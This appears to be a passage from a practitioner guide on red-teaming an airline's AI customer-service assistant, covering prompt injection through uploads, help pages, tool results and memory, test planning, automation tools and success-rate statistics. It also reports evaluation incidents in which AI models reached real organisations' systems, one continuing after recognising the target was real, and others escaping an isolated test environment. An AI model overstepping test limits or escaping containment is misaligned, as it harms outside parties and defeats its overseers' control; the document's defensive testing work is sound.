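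A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the airline approved, and the publisher may have released a bad file. The airline cannot compute a checksum for a model it reaches over the internet, but it can record the version and repeat its tests when the provider changes the model. Controls on tools still matter, because a refund cap works the same way whether the fault came from a customer's message or from the model itself.

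### Runaway cost

A broken tool can run up costs just as an attacker's message can. If a booking system returns "temporarily unavailable, please try again" and the assistant keeps trying, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step. If each step adds *s* tokens, the model has to read *s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *sn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens a step, that is 55,000 tokens for ten steps and about 5 million for a hundred. The hundred steps cost about 92 times as much as the ten, although some providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

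The team can reproduce this in a test copy with a low spending limit by making the look-up tool return the same error every time and asking one ordinary question about a booking. The team then counts the tool calls, tokens and charges in the logs, because the customer sees only a slow reply, perhaps with an apology.

A limit on the number of messages wouldn't help here, because the customer sent only one. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 entry calls for circuit breakers, code that stops an agent when it passes a limit. The airline could end any task after eight tool calls or 50 cents of spending. It also needs a spending limit for each customer, because an attacker could use up a single daily budget for the whole assistant and leave every other passenger without help for the rest of the day.

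### Wrong answers that trigger actions

OWASP's 2026 list calls misinformation a "system-level failure", in a passage that Help Net Security quotes, because applications now use a model's output to call tools, authorise actions and determine a system's state. A mistake about the system's state can cost the airline money even when everyone is honest. If the refund tool pays a customer 200 dollars but the connection drops before it confirms the payment, the assistant may wrongly conclude that the refund failed and pay again.

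The team can reproduce this with the pretend ledger. It sets the test tool to record the payment but return a timeout, then has a tester ask for a refund that the airline owes. The reply might be "Your refund of 200 dollars is on its way", which looks like a pass, but two entries in the ledger show that the application issued the refund twice. To prevent this, the airline can give each refund a reference number and have the payment system ignore a second request with the same number.

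According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends having the model verify claims before it acts. This may catch careless mistakes, but a model that misread a help page once could easily misread it again. For refunds, a check in code is safer. The payment software can look up whether the flight was late and refuse the refund if it wasn't. This would also stop refunds caused by the planted help page when the customer's flight was on time.

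### Two public competitions

The largest test of such attacks on agents was a public competition on Gray Swan AI's online platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants competed for 171,800 dollars in prizes by trying to make anonymised agents break their rules, and they succeeded repeatedly against every model. The agents had simulated tools, and the scenarios included leaking medical records and making forbidden purchases. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes reviewed appeals.

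*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that covered only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide what had happened in its final reply. A program checked the agent's tool calls or other actions for the harmful one, and a second model judged the reply.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
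|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The similar rates in the last row don't show that agents failed to improve, because the models, tasks and definition of success all changed. The 2025 paper also reports rates per user session, which are higher. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect injection and 5.7% with direct injection. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose what to attack, so the comparison wasn't controlled, but the gap is wide enough that the airline should probably spend more time on uploads and help pages than on the chat box.

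In the successor, the rate for each model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking has limited use for a team choosing a model today. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their attackers had more information than most real ones, including the earlier conversation and the exact action to trigger. They treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

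Even so, the 0.5% success rate understates the risk of a working attack, because it counts all the failed attempts people made while searching for one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who finds one such attack on the airline's assistant can therefore reuse it with a much higher chance of success. Switching to another model might not help, since the attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

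## How do practitioners plan a test pass?

A test pass is one planned round of adversarial testing on one version of an application, from scoping to report. The airline could spend months on the attacks described so far, so its team needs to plan which attacks to try, how often to try them, which copy of the assistant to test and whose permission to get.

### The published methods

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which OWASP published in January 2025, divides the work into four phases according to the part of the product under test:

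- **Model.** Testers probe the bare model for bias, toxic output and ways around its safety training.
- **Implementation.** They attack the controls that the airline added, such as the system prompt, the filters and the document search.
- **System.** They examine the servers, outside components, access rights and spending limits.
- **Runtime.** They study what happens when people and other software act on the output, for example whether a refunds supervisor approves whatever the assistant recommends.

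This division helps with repairs. OWASP gives the example of an image link that carries private data out of a chat. Developers can control what the model writes and can also clean web addresses before the chat page displays them. The phases don't have to follow each other closely. The airline might test models while choosing a supplier and leave the runtime phase until staff are using the product.

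The Guide gives less help with deciding what to leave out. Its checklists contain more than 200 items, from demographic bias to patterns in a computer's power consumption. OWASP described them as a list of techniques for each organisation to choose from, and promised more practical procedures later.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The draft was open for comment in July, and OWASP published the manual on 20 October. NeuralTrust described the July draft in more detail. During reconnaissance, for example, testers may infer which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. In the persistence phase, they check whether an attack can outlast a single chat by corrupting the agent's memory or tools.

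The Japan AI Safety Institute pays more attention to administration. Its method has 15 steps, and the first five cover management approval, budget, planning, the test environment and whom to call if something breaks. The institute judged that the attack stage demanded too much expertise for a general guide, so it ran an exercise on an application with retrieval and added what it learned to its guidance. The exercise is evidence that a team can follow the steps, but finding out whether the method catches more faults than another would require comparing the two.

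Microsoft's red team describes each operation by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the impact first and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it.

| Method | Order of the steps before an attack |
|---|---|
| Guide (OWASP) | Scope, agreement with other departments, approach, objectives, threat model, reconnaissance |
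| Manual (OWASP) | Planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Objectives and scope, system description, threats, attack scenarios |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Approval, budget and team, system description and scope, environment, escalation, risk scenarios, attack scenarios |
| Microsoft | Impact, then possible routes to it |

In each method, a team should know what it wants to find out before it writes attacks, but the methods differ on whether to study the system or list the threats first. The Guide puts threat modelling before reconnaissance, while the Manual makes reconnaissance the second step and then marks known threats on a map of the system. The Manual's order makes more sense for an outside tester, who has to find a refund tool before listing what might go wrong with it. The order makes little difference for the airline's own staff, because they can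 have the system diagrams on the first day.

In the Japanese method, the team sets the emergency procedure before working out the risks. This order is a little awkward, because the team can't write a good rule for stopping until it knows what might go wrong. But waiting would be worse, because people discussing an attack are tempted to try it. The airline can write its rules early and revise them once it has a threat model.

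### Objective and system description

The airline could ask whether a customer, the author of an uploaded document or a partner hotel can make version 3.2 of the assistant cause any of five named harms. With a vaguer objective like "Test the assistant's security", the team could never tell when it had finished. The objective includes the version number because a new system prompt can change the results, and the Japan AI Safety Institute lists changes to system prompts among the reasons to test again.

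The institute also recommends holding the first pass early enough before release to leave time for repairs. If the airline's pass ends on a Friday and the launch is on Monday, managers can only postpone the launch or accept the faults the team found.

To describe the system, the institute has the lead tester collect system and network diagrams and trace how information enters and leaves the model. The tester then records whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the organisation's own work, because this affects how the team can test it. The airline rents its model, so testers can send it prompts but can't inspect it (black-box testing). It wrote the refund tool itself, so testers can read the code that should enforce the 200-dollar limit (white-box testing).

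The description should also cover which databases and websites the model can read, where its output goes, whether it learns from users' conversations and which defences are already in place. A diagram with a box marked "booking tool" is too vague, because the team needs to know which database account the tool uses and whether that account can change records.

OWASP suggests that products closely tied to a company's other systems may need a test in which the team has some inside knowledge or assumes a break-in has already happened. The airline could give most of its testers the full description and have one work without it, to see how much an outsider could discover.

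### Rules of engagement and team

The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may touch, when they must stop and whom they tell. The airline's might include the following:

- **Environment.** Testers use a copy of the assistant with invented passengers and the pretend ledger. The Japanese institute warns that tests on a live system can slow it down, and that hostile prompts can damage a product that learns from its users. A copy may behave differently from the live product, so the team records every known difference.
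- **Limits.** Testers don't open real customers' records or flood the rented model with requests. Its provider has other customers, and its terms may cap the number of queries.
- **Alarms.** Monitoring stays on, and one member of the security staff knows which accounts belong to testers.
- **Emergencies.** Everyone stops if real customer data appears or real money moves. The team reports an urgent fault to a named manager the same day, without waiting for the final report.
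- **Outside testers.** The contract covers confidentiality, subcontracting, security measures and liability.

The airline has to choose whether to leave its alarms on during the test. The Japanese institute suggests asking for temporary changes to monitoring, such as suppressing alerts, because a test can produce a huge number of them. But OWASP includes detection and response among the things a team may test, and with the alarms off the airline would not learn whether its staff notice an attack. Having one informed person on duty also helps if a real attack begins during the test, when everyone else might assume the testers were responsible.

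The institute wants the lead tester to be independent of the manager who develops and provides the product. That manager supplies information and the test environment, and later plans the repairs, but has a release date to meet and so has a reason to prefer a small test. The rest of the team should include people who know the subject, such as a refunds supervisor and someone who helps disabled passengers.

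### Threat model and entry points

In the Japanese method, people with different knowledge build each risk scenario together. The lead tester identifies a weak point, technical staff judge whether an attack there would work and how far it would spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business. At the airline, the tester might notice that partner hotels can edit help pages. A developer would then estimate that an edited page would reach 5% of chats, and the finance department would work out the cost of the improper refunds.

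The institute also suggests inventing typical users to make it easier to imagine what people will type. The airline might invent a passenger who writes in Tagalog, one who is late for a flight and types half a sentence, and one who uploads a blurred medical certificate. None of them means harm, but each could get a wrong answer that a team thinking only about attackers would miss.

Microsoft's advice to start with the impact works well for refunds. The team starts with a payment that the airline doesn't owe and traces it back to five entry points. In chat, a customer could talk the assistant into paying. An uploaded document could contain an instruction to pay. A help page could list a payment that no policy allows. A tool could fail to confirm a refund, so that the assistant pays twice. Memory could contain a false note that staff had already approved a refund.

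The map should also record who controls the text at each entry point. Any customer can type in the chat, but an uploaded itinerary may come from a travel agency, and a tool result may include a special request that a passenger typed weeks earlier. The memory tests start with a false note already in the store, and the upload tests cover whether a document can get such a note stored. Without this division, two testers might record the same attack under different entry points.

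The other four harms are disclosure of another customer's data, exposure of hidden context, a false statement of policy and runaway cost. The team can check OWASP's risk lists for harms it has forgotten, although the lists don't show which ones would hurt this airline most.

### Twenty-five cells and 400 runs

A grid of five entry points by five harms has 25 cells. Ofcom's narrow definition of red teaming would cover only the five cells in the chat column.

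The airline's team has decided that it can afford 400 runs, each of which is one attempt at one test case. If a person needs three minutes to check a run, checking them all takes 20 hours. An even split would give each cell 16 runs, but some cells matter much more than others and some would test nearly the same thing twice. The team therefore strikes one cell and merges six:

- **Help page and hidden context: struck.** Every customer's chat uses the same system prompt, so an attacker who wanted to read it could open a chat and ask. Planting a help page would take more work and show the answer to somebody else.
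- **Tool result and hidden context: merged with upload and hidden context.** In both cases the attacker supplies a text and reads the reply. Some upload runs can put the same request in the special-requests field of a booking.
- **Memory and hidden context: merged with chat and hidden context.** A stored request for the system prompt is much like a chat message that arrives a day late. The tester can spread some chat attempts over two conversations.
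- **Tool result and false policy: merged with upload and false policy.** Both test whether the assistant presents a customer's text as the airline's own rule.
- **Memory and false policy: merged with memory and wrong refund.** The tester plants a note that the customer is owed 200 dollars, asks what the customer is entitled to and then asks for the money. One conversation tests both harms.
- **Help page and runaway cost: merged with upload and runaway cost.** A text in either place could tell the assistant to keep searching, and the same limit on tool calls should stop it.
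- **Memory and runaway cost: merged with chat and runaway cost.** A stored note could make every later chat a little more expensive, but the customer's spending limit should cover both.

Most of these mergers depend on one defence protecting both routes. If the airline later moves document search to separate software with its own limits, help pages and uploads will need separate cost tests. The team should keep its reasons for each merger with the plan so that the next team can check whether they still hold.

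Eighteen cells remain. The team gives 40 runs to each of six priority cells and 10 to each of the other twelve:

| Harm | Chat | Upload | Help page | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Another customer's data | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden context | 10 | 10 | Struck | Merged | Merged |
| False policy | 40 | 10 | 10 | Merged | Merged |
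| Runaway cost | 10 | 10 | Merged | 10 | Merged |

The 6 priority cells get 40 runs each, for a total of 240, and the other 12 cells get 10 each, for a total of 120. The last 40 runs are for free exploration, in which testers may try anything the rules of engagement allow.

Three of the cells are priorities because they involve refunds, and money could leave the airline without staff seeing the request. The two data cells involve attacks through text from outsiders, which succeeded far more often than direct requests in the 2025 competition on Gray Swan AI's platform. A planted help page could also expose many customers who did nothing unusual. The last priority cell, false policy in the chat, consists mostly of honest questions about bags, delays and refunds. The failure can happen without an attacker and could affect any customer who asks a question.

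Some serious harms get only 10 runs because the team can test them better by sending requests straight to the booking and refund tools. These requests check the access limits without the model and don't count towards the 400. A false policy on a help page also gets 10 runs, because the assistant's job is to repeat what the help pages say and it would probably repeat a false policy too. The remedy is to control who can edit the pages.

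Within a cell, the team has to choose between trying more attacks and repeating the same ones. Forty runs could cover eight different attacks five times each, or two attacks twenty times each. For a first pass, more variety is probably better because the team doesn't yet know which approach might work. Ten runs allow little variety or repetition, and they can reveal only faults that occur fairly often.

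### Success criteria and the stopping rule

The team writes down what counts as a successful attack before it sees any replies. Otherwise, a tester who has spent an afternoon on an attack may count a vague answer as a success.

| Harm | A run counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| Wrong refund | The pretend ledger records a payment that the airline's rules don't allow |
| Another customer's data | A planted value reaches a reply, link or log that the wrong person can read |
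| Hidden context | A reply contains a code word from the hidden text, or a tester confirms a paraphrase |
| False policy | A reply contradicts the airline's written policy |
| Runaway cost | One task uses more than eight tool calls or costs more than 50 cents |

The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes three levels of proof: showing that an attack might be possible, giving evidence that it is likely to work, and carrying it out. The airline can require testers to carry out refund attacks because the ledger is fake. For an outdated component with a published fault, confirming that the airline runs the faulty version may be enough, since an actual attack could break the test system.

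The team also needs its baseline of honest refund requests, which come on top of the 400 runs.

The whole pass needs a criterion too. OWASP mentions the number and severity of the faults found, but adds that the real measure is whether the team tested the use cases and attack scenarios it had defined. That seems right, because paying testers by the number of faults would encourage them to report the same fault in several forms, and would make a careful test of a well-built product look like a waste of money.

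A stopping rule sets when testers leave each cell and when they end the pass. Leaving a cell as soon as an attack works distorts the attack success rate. Suppose testers repeat an attack until it first succeeds, on attempt *N*, and report a rate of 1/*N*. If the true rate is *p*, the average reported rate is *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*). For an attack that works 5% of the time, the average is about 16%, more than three times the true rate. The team should therefore finish the planned runs even after a success, unless continuing would be dangerous.

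The developers should also leave the test copy unchanged until the pass ends. If somebody corrects the system prompt after run 200, the results from before and after the change will be for different products. A fault that already threatens real customers needs immediate repair, so the airline would fix the live product but not the test copy. If time runs out before run 400, the report should list the unfinished cells as untested.

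### Does a matrix make testers look only where it points?

A team with an 18-box matrix may see its job as filling in the boxes. The matrix has no row for insults, biased treatment or dangerous advice, so a tester who noticed that the assistant was ruder to passengers with foreign names would have nowhere to record it. A full matrix could also lead managers to think the team had tested everything. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that OWASP's advice to buyers of red teaming treats vague claims of complete coverage as a warning sign and custom testing that produces new findings as a good sign.

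Reserving one run in ten for exploration partly addresses this objection, but how much it helps depends on how the team uses those runs. If they come last, tired testers may spend them on unfinished cells, and anything new will turn up too late to change the plan. The airline could give 20 exploratory runs to customer-service staff who haven't seen the matrix, before the other tests begin. It could use the other 20 to follow up surprises, such as a strange reply in one of the cells. Any new kind of failure would get its own cell in the next pass.

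Exploration answers only part of the objection, because all 40 runs still go through the assistant. Testers could not have found the outdated component in Microsoft's video-processing case through conversation, so the airline also needs a conventional security test of the servers and software around the assistant.

Dropping the matrix would not necessarily widen the search. Without one, testers tend to follow their own interests and skills, and someone good at jailbreaks could easily spend all 400 runs in the chat box. The matrix would at least show the gap as an empty help-page column.

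The airline can use its own results to decide whether 40 exploratory runs are enough. If those runs reveal three serious faults that fit no cell, while the other 360 reveal two, the matrix is missing something important and the next pass should include more exploration. If they reveal nothing new, the evidence is weaker, because explorers who know the product well may repeat what they already expect. Bringing in different explorers would then be a better test than adding runs.

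## How is a test pass run, and what should be left to automation?

The airline's team has a plan with eighteen cells, a budget of 400 runs and a test copy of version 3.2 of the assistant. It also has the system diagrams, but it starts with reconnaissance because the copy may not match them. A tester asks a few ordinary questions about bags and bookings and compares the log with the diagrams. If the log shows a call to a seat-change tool that the diagrams leave out, the team has found a new entry point before sending any attack. If the log shows no tool calls, the team has to repair the logging first, or it won't be able to tell whether the assistant paid a refund or only promised one.

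Some testing software includes this step. Promptfoo (2025), a company that makes such software, describes an attacking agent that lists an application's tools and tests their limits before it ranks possible attacks. In one example, the agent uses a patient-search tool to find existing patients and then tries their details in an appointment tool. The airline's testers should likewise check whether the booking look-up returns enough information to request a refund.

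### From a lucky hit to a test case

Customer-service staff use the first 20 exploratory runs, and the testers then start testing the priority cells by hand. Suppose a tester uploads an itinerary stating that the airline's schedule desk has already approved 200 dollars for a cancelled flight. The tester asks about luggage, but the mock ledger records a payment.

One payment proves that the fault exists, but the tester may not know what caused it. Perhaps an earlier chat left a note in the assistant's memory. The tester saves the exact file and messages, resets the account and repeats the attack in 20 fresh chats. If three of them end in a payment, the estimated attack success rate is 15%. The first payment doesn't count towards this rate, because it was the reason for the repeats.

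The tester then removes one part of the attack at a time to see which parts matter. If the attack usually fails, each removal needs many attempts to test. Suppose an attack succeeds 15% of the time, and the tester deletes its mention of the schedule desk. Ten failures in a row would be weak evidence that the deleted words mattered, because the unchanged attack would also fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Thirty failures in a row would be much better evidence, since the chance of that with the unchanged attack is less than 1%.

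The finished test case specifies the entry point (an upload), the goal (an undeserved refund) and the success criterion (a payment in the ledger). It also includes the file, the messages and the starting state (a new account with no stored notes). A colleague should be able to run it without asking the tester anything.

A program can now vary the attack. Five wordings, four languages and three file types make 60 versions, and running each five times gives 300 runs. At three minutes per run, a person would need 15 hours to check them, but a program can check the ledger in seconds. The plan's limit of 400 runs was based on the time people need to check them, so the team can probably add these runs to the 400. It should report them separately, or one weakness tested 300 times would dominate the pass's results.

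The program can write all its versions in advance or use each reply to improve the next attempt. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. For the same number of queries, an attacking model that refined its attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the difference was larger when there were many queries. Their success rate is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked, so it can't fall as the attacker makes more attempts. The airline's 15% is a share of attempts, so the two rates aren't comparable.

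### What to log

The log should let somebody explain a run months later and repeat it as closely as possible. For each run, the airline's team records:

- the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, and the version of the system prompt
- the complete input, including retrieved passages and stored notes
- every tool call and its result
- the reply before filtering and what the customer saw
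- the version of any model that wrote the attack or judged the result

The provider might update the rented model without changing its general name, so the team should save the most specific version name available.

A full transcript also lets the team score a run again if the first scoring rule was wrong. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, describe a chatbot whose developers had told it not to reveal a hidden database table. On the 614th attempt in one session, the reply began "Request not permitted" and then listed the table's contents. A program that looked for refusals would have recorded a failed attack, and nobody could have corrected the mistake without the saved reply.

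A team can also use stored replies to compare scoring rules. The scanner garak can run several detectors over the same set of replies, so the team can add a detector without generating new replies. The transcripts contain working attacks, so the airline should restrict who can read them.

### How testing tools are built

Most testing tools have the same five parts under different names. The table uses the terms in the documentation for PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo.

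| Part | What it does in the airline's pass | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target connector | Logs in as a test passenger and sends a message or file | Target | Generator | Target |
| Source of test inputs | Supplies messages and itineraries | Dataset | Probe | Plugin |
| Variation | Rewords or translates an input, or turns it into an image | Converter | Buff | Strategy |
| Judge | Checks the ledger for a payment | Scorer | Detector | Evaluation engine |
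| Store of results | Keeps the transcripts and scores | Memory | Report and hit log | Report |

In garak, "generator" means the model under test, which generates the replies, not the part that supplies the attacks.

Microsoft says users of its PyRIT tool can swap the parts, stack several converters, and choose a target that isn't a language model. For an indirect injection, the first target can be a storage area where PyRIT leaves a file, and the second can be the assistant that later reads it. The airline's upload tests need this arrangement. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page also describes attacks over several turns and a web interface, CoPyRIT, for people who test by hand.

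NVIDIA and outside contributors maintain the open-source scanner garak, according to its *LLM vulnerability scanner* page. A user names a model, and garak sends it a selection of probes and reports how often each detector found a failure. Like benchmark scores, these results help compare models, but testing the airline's refunds would require someone to write a detector that reads the ledger.

Promptfoo uses more information about the application. Its *Red team Configuration* page lists a description of the system's purpose among the main settings, and the software uses this description to guide the attacks it generates. For the airline, it could write attacks about refunds and baggage. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company, subject to the usual closing conditions, and that it would keep developing the open-source version. The purchase would give OpenAI control of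 a tool that customers can use to test both OpenAI's models and its competitors', though customers can inspect the open-source code.

Giskard is the name of both a company and its free Python library. Giskard's *AI Agent Evaluation and Red Teaming Platform* page describes scenarios, which are messages or short conversations, and checks, which are rules that the replies must satisfy. Developers can run these with their ordinary software tests, so the library suits repeating old attacks after every change. It also has one scan for security faults and another for poor answers from retrieved documents. The second scan might help with the airline's honest questions about baggage. The company's paid platform, Giskard Hub, adds shared workspaces and scheduled tests.

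Giskard warns that its scan results do not guarantee safety or compliance. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide to another testing toolkit, gives a similar warning about passing its own tests, because a language model scores a finite set of cases and the results vary by chance.

For the airline, the connector probably matters more than which tool the team chooses. Any of these tools would miss the upload route and the refund tool if the team connected it directly to the rented model. To check the connection, the team should first use the chosen tool to repeat an attack that already worked by hand. If it records no payment in 30 runs of the schedule-desk attack, the connection is probably faulty.

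### People against programs

Mulla and colleagues made the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform where people try to extract hidden flags from language model applications. The attempts covered 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. Users could type into a chat page or send requests from their own programs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which sessions were automated.

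Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation was rare, appearing in 347 cases (about 5%), where a case is one user's work on one challenge. The paper incorrectly describes this share as 5.2% of users in some places and 5.2% of attacks in others.

Mulla and colleagues all worked at Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, so they had a commercial interest in the platform's reputation. The study's design is a bigger problem, because users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled to begin with. But people also had more reason to automate the hardest challenges, which would make automation look worse than it is.

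The way the researchers labelled sessions also favoured automation. They began by treating sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt, manual or automated, had a 0.5% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 4% of the time, and one of 472 about 91%. The study may therefore show mostly that more attempts bring more success, although programs do make repeated attempts much easier.

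The paper's speed figures are less reliable. It claims that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster, but its medians, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of nearly eight. It also reports how long manual attackers took to solve a challenge that, according to its own table, nobody solved by hand.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. This is sensible advice, but their results don't establish it. Users who combined manual and automated approaches solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. The lower rate doesn't show that the combination is worse, though, because some of those users may have turned to a program only after failing by hand.

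GPT-Red is a much stronger automated attacker than most Crucible users could have had access to. OpenAI trained it against models that were learning to resist its attacks, using roughly as much computing power as for the equivalent training stage of its recent main models. Wallace and colleagues then took scenarios from the second Gray Swan competition, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had the highest success rate. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it couldn't try an attack on the target first, and better when it could.

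Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people might find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not try. In this comparison, GPT-Red was given the goal and the place to insert its text, so it didn't have to identify a help page as a way in. In another trial, it attacked an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including a price cut to 50 cents. People had again chosen the goals and described the system.

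A smaller model did much worse on new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks from plain descriptions of what an attacker wanted. Training raised its average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on goals it had trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on new ones.

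The two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and garak's detectors judged the new ones. The smaller gain on new goals is still probably a better guide for the airline, whose refund rules won't have been in anybody's training data. Both versions scored zero on some new goals because the software that prepared the instructions had changed the goal too much. Padmakumar and colleagues did not compare their model with human testers.

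Automation can also give false reassurance if a program only replays old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to each target could defeat all twelve published defences it studied. Most of these defences had originally reported almost no successful attacks, but in weaker tests that often used fixed sets of prompts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed ones. Its adaptive tests used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, while its fixed tests used 420, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Fixed sets are still good regression tests.

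For the airline, programs should handle repeats, translations and long searches wherever a ledger, code word or cost limit can settle the result. People should choose the harms, explore without the matrix, check answers about baggage and investigate replies that nobody expected. The evidence for the tasks given to programs is better than the evidence for those given to people. Each of these studies gave the attacker a goal in advance, so none measured how well people or programs notice a harm that nobody thought to test.

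### Why the test needs containment

A test can harm people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

All three tests were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package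 that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it is judging its own products. It was discussing an independent review with METR, an evaluation organisation. Once the models had evidence that the systems were real, the newest one stopped, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. A team therefore can't count on a model to stop at the limits of the test.

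Checking for accidental connections would not have prevented two other incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown fault and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

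A careless test of the airline's assistant could pay out real money or email a real passenger, even though the assistant has fewer tools and is much less dangerous than a model told to break into computers. If somebody copies the wrong address, a program could send 300 hostile files to the live website. An attacking agent that can run its own code needs stricter isolation.

The team should block all outgoing connections from the test machines except those on a short list that includes the model provider and the team's own server for catching leaked code words. Neither the assistant nor the attacking program should be able to change the block. Before the first run and after every change to the set-up, somebody should try to reach a forbidden address from each machine and confirm that it fails. The instructions should also state accurately which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks accurate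 instructions would probably have kept its models off the internet, but it hasn't tested that, so the network block is still necessary. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

The invented passengers' passwords should work only in the test copy. The team should remove the live payment key from the refund tool, since a key that is only switched off could be switched on again by mistake. All email should go to an internal mailbox. The attacking program needs a spending limit and its own accounts, so that the logs show which actions came from it. Permission matters for outside services too. On its *Red teaming* page, for example, OpenAI tells users of its testing service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test.

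People can follow the rules of engagement on when to stop, but a program running overnight needs an automatic stop. The airline could end the session as soon as a machine tries to reach an unlisted address, a tool returns a record that doesn't belong to an invented passenger, or spending passes the limit. Emails or payments could already be waiting to go out, so the stop should also cut the network connection and cancel the test passwords. The person on duty needs the authority to do this without asking the product's manager.

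After a stop, the team should keep the logs, find out what the program reached and tell anyone affected before restarting. It should also check the network logs after sessions that seemed to go well. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't begin its review until 23 July, and the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

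## How are results scored, reported and turned into fixes?

When the 400 runs end, the airline's team has a folder of transcripts, a pretend ledger and a tally for each cell of its plan. Suppose the cell for wrong refunds through uploads covers eight attacks, each tried five times, and three of those 40 runs led to a payment. Then 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The share of attacks that worked at least once is 12.5% if one attack produced all three payments, or 37.5% if three different attacks did. People use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts and the share of attacks.

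### What a success rate has to state

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which attempts it covers, how many tries each attack had and who or what judged the replies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term is misleading, because published rates usually give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal often counts as reached if any one try succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the opposite rule, under which a case counts only if every try succeeds, so extra tries can lower the rate but never raise it.

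If each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 2% and *k* = 50, that is 64%. A vendor who reports 2% and a critic who reports 64% may therefore be describing the same fault in the same product.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. If testers have ten wordings, one that works 20% of the time and nine that never work, the average success rate is 2%. The formula for independent attempts gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times has only about a 10% chance. An attacker who adapts each message to the last reply, as GPT-Red did, will probably do better than the formula predicts.

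To allow for such differences, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the success probability as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta curve did not fit its own data. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a long tail succeeded only rarely. A team that has the full log can avoid the problem by listing each attack's success rate beside the average.

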